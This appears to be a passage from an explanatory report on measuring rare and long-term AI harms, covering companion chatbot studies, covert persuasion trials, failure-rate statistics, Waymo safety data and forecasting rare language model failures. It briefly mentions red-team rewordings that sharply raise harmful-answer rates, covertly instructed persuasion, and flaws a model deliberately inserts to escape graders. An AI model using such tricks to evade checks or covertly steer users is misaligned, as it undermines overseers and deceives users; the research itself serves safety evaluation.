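Most of these trials lasted a month or less, and the one in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the longitudinal effects of personalised models, lasted five days. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and contacted them again about a year later. In the second survey, people more involved with chatbots reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person. But the first survey had not asked about time with other people, so the team could not tell whether chatbots had replaced time with friends or whether people who already had little company had kept using chatbots.

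Only 439 people (37%) answered the second survey. Most of the others had left the recruitment platform, so the team had no way to reach them. People who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to return, and so were people with higher well-being. The study understates the harm if the heavy users who left were mainly those in trouble, but it may overstate the harm if most of them had simply lost interest. The team applied a statistical correction, but this cannot fully make up for differences that nobody measured.

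Dropout can bias a randomized trial too. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey. If the people who left the one-day group were becoming less lonely, those who remained would be lonelier on average, and the two-week break would look more helpful than it was. The team reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar results.

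Developers also change their models while a study is running. Zhang and colleagues did not know whether Character.AI had altered its models or moderation between the surveys. An update can suddenly change a chatbot's manner, as OpenAI's over-agreeable GPT-4o update did in 2025, so people who use a chatbot for a year may be using several different products. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by running a model with public weights, which they could keep fixed, but it was much smaller than the leading systems. Random assignment also helps, because an update that reaches every group at once doesn't favour any of them, but it can still be hard to say which version the result describes.

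### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

Even a large trial will contain very few people in a severe mental health crisis, but developers can look for them among all their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every million weekly users, that is about 700, 1,500 and 1,500 people, with some overlap. At the 0.07% rate, a trial the size of Fang and colleagues' would include fewer than one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a typical week.

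These figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People experienced psychosis and planned suicide long before chatbots existed, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. To judge whether 0.07% is high, researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT, measured in the same way over the same period. OpenAI gave no such comparison. Even if the two rates were the same, a chatbot could be making existing delusions worse without increasing the number of people who have them.

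The counts are also uncertain. OpenAI warned that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of rare cases. Suppose that 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 400 of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It will flag about 700 people, or 0.07% of users, which is the share OpenAI reported, and about 300 of them will be false alarms.

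OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. This estimate covers only the model's answers, so to find out whether users fared better, OpenAI would have to follow them over time, ideally after giving the update to a randomly chosen group first. But if it expected the update to protect people in crisis, it would have good reason to give it to everyone at once.

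### Losing a skill or missing a tool

To test whether AI erodes a skill, researchers can compare the later unaided work of people who practised with AI with that of similar people who practised without it. This is a better test than just taking the AI away and seeing how well people do. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that someone who does worse without a tool may simply be missing the tool. An accountant is slower without a spreadsheet, for example, even if using one hasn't damaged their abilities.

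In one mathematics experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues re-examined, AI greatly improved students' practice scores. In a later exam without AI, students who had used an AI tutor designed to guide them did not do detectably better or worse. Students who had used unrestricted AI did worse, but that result depended on the statistical method. Their review also cites a study in which doctors detected fewer adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel, in colonoscopies without AI after its use had become routine. The study was observational, so other changes may explain the drop.

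### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company could secretly instruct its chatbot to influence the opinions of millions of users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of influence on 3,160 registered voters from three American states. They built a chatbot service and let people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

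Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by an estimated 1 percentage point, while one open conversation shifted it by 21. The confidence interval for the hidden persuasion estimate runs from -1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect may be zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, hidden persuasion had a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of hidden persuasion was growing.

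The chatbot seldom had a chance to raise the topic. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the team added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for all participants. Even then, 40% never encountered it. When the chatbot did raise the topic, the relevant sentences came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants still rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

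The comparison between 1 and 21 points probably overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the team measured its effect immediately, when some of the hidden arguments were already weeks old. In a side experiment by the same team, a persuasive chatbot's effect on attitudes to social media fell by about 40% in three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would still be much larger than that of the hidden arguments.

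This is good evidence that a slow harm many people feared is small, at least in this form. But it covers only one issue and a deliberately restrained instruction. A company could train a model to be more persuasive or to push a broader political outlook across many topics. Velez and colleagues argue that stronger efforts like these would be easier to detect, but note that even small effects could matter in a close election.

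### Should developers state a follow-up period?

Li and colleagues propose that AI providers state what their safety evidence covers: which outputs and patterns of use they tested, whom they studied, how the system was configured and how long they followed users. The developer of a companion chatbot might have to disclose, for example, that it had studied adults for four weeks. Users and regulators could then see that the developer had no evidence about the effects of using the chatbot for a year.

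The main objection to long studies is that they are expensive and could delay useful products. A delay would deprive lonely people of help if, as some studies suggest, AI companions give them at least temporary relief. A developer that waited a year for results might also find its model out of date. Li and colleagues reply that the amount of evidence required should depend on the product, so a tool for an isolated task would need much less than a persistent personal adviser. Developers could also test reversible safeguards while gathering better evidence.

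The objection is strong against a rule that makes every developer wait for long-term results, but much weaker against one that only requires developers to state their follow-up period. A developer with no long-term evidence could say so and release the product anyway. It could then keep studying willing users after release, as they build up long histories of use. Such research would involve very sensitive conversations, so Li and colleagues want its design to include consent, limits on how long data is kept, and secure access.

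## How many tests does it take to show that a failure is rare?

Some AI failures need no build-up. A model may give a dangerous answer or delete a company's files too rarely for any tester to see it. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model behaves well in all of them, its failure rate may be zero, but it may also be well above zero. A short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

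### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails any one test. It passes a test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

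p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n tests, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. This means that a model with a failure rate of 3/n or higher would pass all n tests at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean, as people often assume, that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would cause 3,000 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure, and more if any test fails.

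| Failures seen in n tests | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.8 million |

A model can fail less often than the target allows and still not pass. If its true failure rate is one in 3 million, a third of the target rate, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 3 million tests. It needs a failure rate of about one in 28 million to have a 90% chance of no failures in those tests.

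Three million tests would cost $30,000 if each were a short prompt that costs a cent to run, but $30 million if each were a long task for an AI agent that costs $10. In both cases, a person or a program also has to judge 3 million results.

### Four ways to get the wrong answer

The calculation works only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real conversations are very long, and the model fails in 1% of those and never in shorter ones. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000, or 100 failures a day at a million conversations a day. A developer that tests only short conversations will see no failures, however many tests it runs. If instead every test is more likely to cause a failure than anything users do, seeing no failures is stronger evidence of a low failure rate than the calculation implies.

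The test results also have to be independent of each other. Developers often make a large test set by rewording the prompts in a smaller one. If 1,000 prompts are ten versions of each of 100 scenarios, and a model that fails on one version always fails on the other nine, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.3%. Usually, results across versions are only partly correlated. A common correction from survey statistics is to divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and r is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 tests count as about 180, and the bound is about 1.6%.

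The model has to stay the same too. After an update, the old tests count only if the developer has good reason to think that the update did not make failures more likely. Repeated testing can also mislead a careful developer. Suppose the failure rate is exactly 3/n, so a run of n tests has a 5% chance of showing no failures. After each run with a failure, the developer makes a small change that has no effect on the failure rate, and then tests again. Over 14 runs, it has a 51% chance of getting at least one with no failures. If it reports only that run, the result does not support the 95% bound.

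The last requirement is that the person or program grading the tests detects every failure. If an automated grader catches only a share s of failures, the chance of a visible failure on each test is s × p, and the bound becomes 3/(s × n). A grader that catches half the failures doubles the bound to 6/n. Developers can estimate s by planting known failures among the results, though these may be easier to spot than real ones. If the grader never catches a certain kind of failure, such as a subtle flaw that a model deliberately inserts into code, running more tests doesn't help.

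### When almost every alarm is false

Developers also search for rare cases after release by running automated detectors on real conversations. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a real case, such as someone seeking help with a weapon, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a day with a million conversations, the detector would catch nine of the ten real cases and also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so less than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

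When the base rate is only one real case in 100,000, even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half of this detector's alarms to be right, it could flag only about one in 110,000 harmless conversations.

The detector is still useful because it narrows a million conversations to about a thousand and misses only one real case. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, ten or eleven full-time reviewers could check them all. But automatically banning every flagged user would be a bad idea, because the developer would ban more than 100 innocent people for each guilty one.

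A second detector could reduce the reviewers' work. If it also catches 90% of the real cases it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about eight real cases and ten false alarms will remain. This estimate assumes that the two detectors make different mistakes, but both may well flag a novelist's harmless questions about poison.

A developer also can't learn how common real cases are just by counting alarms. The number of false alarms will vary by about 30 from day to day by chance. If the number of real cases doubled from 10 to 20, the detector would raise only nine more alarms, which nobody would notice without checking what was in them.

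### Driving 275 million miles

Self-driving cars illustrate these calculations unusually well because crashes are easier to define than most AI failures, and researchers can compare the cars with human drivers.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

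Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting a ceiling on it. The margin of error on a count of x events is roughly 1.96/√x of the count, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer because deaths would be less frequent. Injuries are much easier to study. Humans have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

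Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars' safety by test-driving them before releasing them to consumers. Google's self-driving project, which later became the robotaxi company Waymo, had test-driven only about 1.3 million miles by then. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and at its current pace of more than 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July. But it drove most of those miles while carrying paying passengers, so the evidence came after the decision to deploy.

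That evidence is strong for serious injuries. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), its cars drove more than 220 million miles up to March 2026 and had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. In June, Waymo put the reduction at 95%. The June figures imply about 58 such crashes at the human rate, compared with 3 actual crashes. Luck would practically never produce a gap that large.

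Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but the evidence is stronger for Los Angeles. Over Waymo's mileage there, human drivers would be expected to have about ten serious crashes, so seeing none is very unlikely to be luck. In Atlanta the expected number is only about 1.9, and a human-level driver would have a 15% chance of having none.

An outside study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, researchers found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. They could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its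 driverless mileage.

### Why deaths are harder

At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles. The chance of seeing none would be e^(−2.4), or about 9%. So even if Waymo had recorded no deaths up to March 2026, the result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. By June the expected number was about 3.0, and the chance of seeing none was still just above 5%. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately.

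The record is also not perfect if every fatal crash involving a Waymo counts. In January 2025, a speeding car set off a collision in San Francisco that killed a passenger in one of the cars waiting at a traffic light. An empty Waymo was waiting in the same line. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, described it as the first fatal crash in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, and died after another car hit the motorcycle. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* quotes the columnist Brad Templeton, a former Waymo adviser, who wrote that Waymo was "apparently not at fault".

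A third death occurred after the period that Waymo's latest figures cover. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that an SUV struck a pedestrian in August 2026 and threw him about 30 feet into the side of a Waymo. The Waymo had detected him entering the road and had already slowed to about 5 miles per hour. Police said nobody was at fault.

It is not obvious which of these crashes should count as failures. If all fatal crashes count, Waymo had at least two by the end of June, while the human rate implies about three deaths by then. A driver with the human rate would have two or fewer about 43% of the time. If only deaths that a Waymo caused count, there seem to have been none, but then the human figure should also leave out deaths that the driver didn't cause. If that halved the expected number, a human-level driver would have a 23% chance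 of causing none. Either way, it is too early to tell whether Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate.

The figure of 1.09 is only a rough standard, because it covers the whole country, including freeways and rural roads, and counts people killed, whereas Waymo's count is of crashes involving its cars. Waymo shows why the units matter with an example in which two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company that compared its own cars' rate of one crash per 100 miles with the overall rate of one per 200 would make its cars look twice as dangerous as they are.

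The 95% fall in serious crashes does not show that deaths also fell by 95%. Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse" includes deaths, so the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe should be two of its three. If so, Waymo has shown that serious crashes in which nobody dies fell from roughly 55 to 1, but it has shown very little about deaths. Its cars have no driver who could be drunk or texting, and they are designed to keep to the speed limit, so they probably do prevent many deaths. That is a good argument, but it rests on how the cars work and on what usually kills people on the roads, and the count of deaths so far adds little to it.

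### What the mileage leaves out

All four assumptions behind the rule of three have caused problems for self-driving cars. Waymo's safety figures cover only surface streets, because it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. In November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the state had taken Waymo's cars off its freeways. The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets did not guarantee that the cars would handle those zones well.

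Robotaxis that run the same software can also fail at the same time. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an apparent shutdown of Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, in Wuhan in April 2026. Its cars stopped across the city, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Thousands of human drivers don't usually make the same mistake at the same time. AI agents that act together raise a similar problem.

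Waymo's software has changed many times over the 271 million miles. The company pools the results from different releases because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. Pooling is reasonable if the releases have become steadily safer, since the older miles then make the current car look worse than it is. It would be misleading if a recent update had introduced a new fault. Developers of language models can rely on pooling even less, because they replace whole models within months.

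Counting the failures has also been difficult. IIHS estimates that people don't report about a third of injury crashes, while robotaxi companies report nearly all of theirs. Waymo therefore raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate to account for the missing reports. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes that a Waymo may help to cause without touching anyone, because police databases don't list vehicles that made no contact. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes one of the more likely ways for a very cautious car to cause harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. An SUV tried to get around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a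 railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Understanding AI included this crash in its review of 78 serious incidents, most of which it attributed to other drivers.

### What engineers knew in 1993

Aircraft engineers faced the same arithmetic by 1993, when Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For software that keeps an aircraft flying, a typical target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

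Butler and Finelli also considered two apparent shortcuts. In the first, engineers fix each fault as they find it, plot how quickly the failure rate is falling and extrapolate, but they would still need an impractical amount of testing to reach rates as low as these. In the second, separate teams write several versions of a program and engineers run them together. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together only once in a billion uses. However, experiments had found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. Checking that the failures were independent enough would take about as much testing as engineers had hoped to avoid. The same objection applies to a developer that puts several AI monitors in a row and multiplies their error rates.

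That year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a record without failures implies about the future. Suppose engineers begin with no idea how reliable a system is, and it then gets through n uses without failing. The chance that it also gets through the next m uses is about n/(n + m). When m equals n, this is one half, so even a long record without failures gives only even odds of another of the same length.

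If people use a model a million times a day and its developer knows nothing about its failure rate before testing, passing 1,000 tests in a row gives the model an even chance of getting through its first minute and a half of use without a failure. To be 95% confident of a whole day without a failure, the developer would need the model to pass about 19 million tests in a row.

Engineers rarely know that little before they start testing. Suppose they have reviewed a design and are 90% sure that it lacks a certain fault, which would cause a failure once in 10,000 uses on average. A system with the fault would have only about a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests, so a clean run reduces the probability that the fault exists from 10% to about 0.5%.

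If the fault instead causes a failure only once in a million uses, passing the same 30,000 tests lowers the probability that the fault exists from 10% to just 9.7%. Nearly all the engineers' confidence still comes from their review of the design, and if that review was poor, the tests will probably not reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini argued more broadly that practical amounts of testing can't justify very high confidence in extreme reliability unless engineers already had strong grounds for it.

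Waymo has some evidence of this kind. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. Simulations can be wrong, but these tested the software on fatal crashes directly, without causing any deaths.

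Developers of language models have less evidence to rely on. Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, so developers cannot review its design as an engineer reviews a braking system. An earlier model's good record is also only weak evidence about a more capable successor. Forecasting from small samples may provide some evidence if researchers can measure how close a model comes to failing.

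### When a few events do most of the harm

The discussion so far has counted all failures equally, however bad they are. For many decisions, the average loss matters more, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by the average harm it does. This average is easy to estimate when all failures are about equally harmful, but very hard when a few are vastly worse than the others.

Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 AI incidents cost $1,000 and the other one costs $100 million. The true average is about $101,000. A researcher who collects 500 incidents has a 61% chance of finding that they all cost $1,000, and will then estimate an average about a hundred times too low. If the sample includes one expensive incident, the estimate will be about $201,000, twice the true average. A sample of this size can't produce an estimate close to the true average.

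Losses from disasters often have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but far more common than a bell curve would suggest. A simple model is the power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^a. The smaller a is, the heavier the tail. When a is 1.16, the worst 20% of events cause 80% of the harm and the worst 1% cause more than half. The sample average then approaches the true average very slowly, and halving the error takes about 150 times as many events, compared with four times as many for ordinary data. If a is 1 or less, the true average is infinite in theory, and the sample average tends to keep growing as more data comes in.

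Nobody has enough data to say how likely extreme AI incidents are. A short history of small incidents is consistent with many possibilities, including some with terrible events that haven't happened yet. Suppose a kind of catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill a million people. It would kill 1,000 people a year on average, but there is about a 90% chance that a century would pass without one. An estimate of the danger based on deaths in that century would then be zero.

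Developers can sometimes limit the severity of a failure even if they can't measure its frequency. For example, a company might let an AI agent spend no more than $1,000 without a person's approval. A single mistaken purchase then costs at most $1,000, so 400 recorded mistakes are enough to estimate the average cost with a standard error of no more than $25. The company can set this limit because it controls the money. It is much harder to limit the harm someone does with dangerous instructions after a model has provided them.

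## Can rare failures be predicted before they happen?

A model that passes a test may still have come close to failing it. Suppose a developer sends a model two dangerous requests and the model refuses both. If the developer kept repeating them, one might get a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and the other less than once in a million. Trying each request once doesn't show this difference. Developers can use these failure rates to estimate how often a model will fail at a scale they can't test.

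Predictions matter most for failures that are too rare for realistic tests to reveal. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent ChatGPT conversations with a new model before its release. OpenAI does not expect this method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Extending a line from a small test

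Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast failures from a test in which none occurred. The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query makes a model produce a specified behaviour. This chance is often small but not zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer.

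Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a test set, for example by sampling many answers to each, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, and every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The team then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line that relates each score to how rare it is. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, the line is

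ln S = aψ + b

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a line like this for many kinds of data. It does not guarantee one for these scores, so researchers have to check.

To forecast the worst of n queries, we need the score Q that only one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so −ln n = aQ + b, and therefore

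Q = −(ln n + b)/a

The paper prints this formula with a minus sign before b, apparently by mistake. The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q)).

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is therefore 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%.

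| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Score | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | −2.63 | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | −2.22 | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | −1.81 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | −1.41 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | −1.00 | forecast |

Someone who found the worst of the 100,000 queries and sent it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting the behaviour at least once. Yet none of the 1,000 test queries had more than a one in 10,000 chance of producing it.

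The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. The forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3% if the worst query in 1,000 had been about a third as likely to produce the behaviour, and 6.4% if it had been about three times as likely. Fitting the line to ten scores rather than two reduces this problem but does not remove it.

A deployment can also be risky even if each query is very unlikely to cause harm. If 100,000 people each send a query with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one person receives one. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst query.

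### How accurate the forecasts were

The team tested the method on Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another AI model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, so the team could use 100 to 1,000 queries to make a forecast and then compare it with what happened on up to 90,000 others.

For the worst query, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that it should have held back.

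The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have missed by a factor of more than 1,000. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the forecast and the true value were less than 2 percentage points apart on average.

Most of these results concern the chance that a model answers with one particular sentence. Researchers can calculate this chance directly from the model's probabilities for each successive word, without sampling any answers. But the calculation leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of producing such an answer.

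Jones and colleagues also tried the method on ordinary uses of a model. They wrote multiple-choice questions that each included a bad answer, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down, and varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points when none of the test instructions had yet made the model favour the bad answer, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

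In all these experiments, the larger set of queries came from the same source as the test set and was at most 1,000 times its size. A developer that tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion has to extrapolate to a million times the size of its test set. Its users may also send different kinds of queries from the ones it tested, especially if they are trying to get around its safeguards.

### Rare kinds of query

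Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real messages to chatbots, from a public collection that labels some of them as toxic. They forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

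A forecast can miss rare failures even when the test queries are a fair sample of the real ones. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that usually works. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while 100,000 real queries will contain about ten. If the test set contains none, the line fitted to its results describes only ordinary queries, and even a perfect fit can't predict what the trick will do.

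This may also explain why the two papers found errors in opposite directions. Jones and colleagues generated their queries by repeatedly giving an AI model the same instructions, which probably produced less variety than thousands of real users would. Without rare kinds of query, the noise in a small test set tends to make forecasts too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst behaviour is easier to forecast. They tried this with a small model that had to keep a password secret. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But they had to block any change that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. Without this restriction, the forecasts improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The largest models they trained had 8 billion parameters, so nobody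 knows yet how well the technique works on frontier models.

A small change in wording can make a model far more likely to answer a harmful request. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. One question, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, had less than a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, another small model. A rewording that asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread" had a 19% chance. A developer that tests only one version of each question could therefore misjudge the risk by several orders of magnitude.

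The team could still predict the highest risk among rewordings it had not used, but this was a fairly easy test. It had divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every question had versions in both sets, and the second set was only just over twice as large as the first.

### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

A red team looks for failures where it expects to find them, so it finds far more than random testing would. The share of its attempts that succeed therefore says little about how often ordinary users will see a failure. Importance sampling is a way to correct for this. Testers deliberately include too many dangerous cases, then give each failure a weight that reflects how much rarer its case is in real use:

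weight = (probability of the case in real use) / (probability of the case in the test)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of tests.

Suppose one real query in a million uses a certain trick, and testers use it in half of their 1,000 tests. The weight for each of these cases is 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. If the model fails 100 times, all on the trick, the weights add up to 0.0002. Dividing by 1,000 tests gives a failure rate of one in five million. Testers who sampled real queries at random would need about five million of them to expect one failure.

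The correction requires a good estimate of how common each case is in real use. If the trick appears in ten queries in a million rather than one, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. Testers also have to include every important kind of failure in their search. If most real failures come from a trick nobody has thought of, the estimate will be far too low, and testers won't be able to tell from the data.

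Wu and Hilton (2024) first set out this problem formally for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how likely a random input was to make a small model choose a particular word next. They ran about 4 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and picked words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method they tested could run the model only about 65,000 times, so random sampling would usually have found no examples. Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

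Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probabilities from patterns in the model's internal activity, without finding any input that produced the word. This was less accurate, but they still think the approach is promising because a search can fail completely. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate that a random input has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of doing so. A search could fail in the same way if only an obscure input sets off a model's harmful behaviour.

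Researchers have since applied these ideas to whole answers. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of a model by altering its internal activity, then sample harmful answers from the copy. They weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of harmful answers of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling with the same number of samples would have had only about a 5% chance of finding one harmful answer. In general, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

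*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that better estimates for individual queries could also improve Jones and colleagues' forecasts. But testers need a model's weights to make an unsafe copy of it, and most outsiders don't have the weights of the leading commercial models. Angell and colleagues also rely on an AI judge to recognise harmful answers, and they tested only single questions on small models that don't reason before answering.

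A similar approach works for benchmarks on which models now make few mistakes. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes learning which questions a model tends to get wrong and concentrating the tests on those questions. For models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, this method estimated the error rate with a standard error of about 1% of that rate.

Outsiders can run some searches just by sending queries to a model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, begin with random prompts and keep those that produce the worst responses. They then try similar prompts, keep the worst of those, and repeat. If they kept the worst tenth three times and 30% of the final prompts caused a failure, they would estimate the failure rate among the original prompts as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. The method can produce an estimate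 from as few as 200 queries, and the team used it on the frontier models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

So far they have applied it only to responses that are far too long or that repeat themselves. Their prompts are also computer-generated strings of word fragments that few people would ever type. They warn that their figures are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but not for estimating how often people will see these failures in practice.

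Other researchers train AI agents to do the searching. An agent rewarded only for finding a very rare behaviour will hardly ever be rewarded, so it has little to learn from. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes rewarding agents with a "propensity bound" instead, a mathematical lower bound that gives them a signal before they fully succeed. A lower bound can show that a behaviour is common enough to worry about, but not that it is rare, because the true rate may be much higher.

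### Producing a failure on purpose

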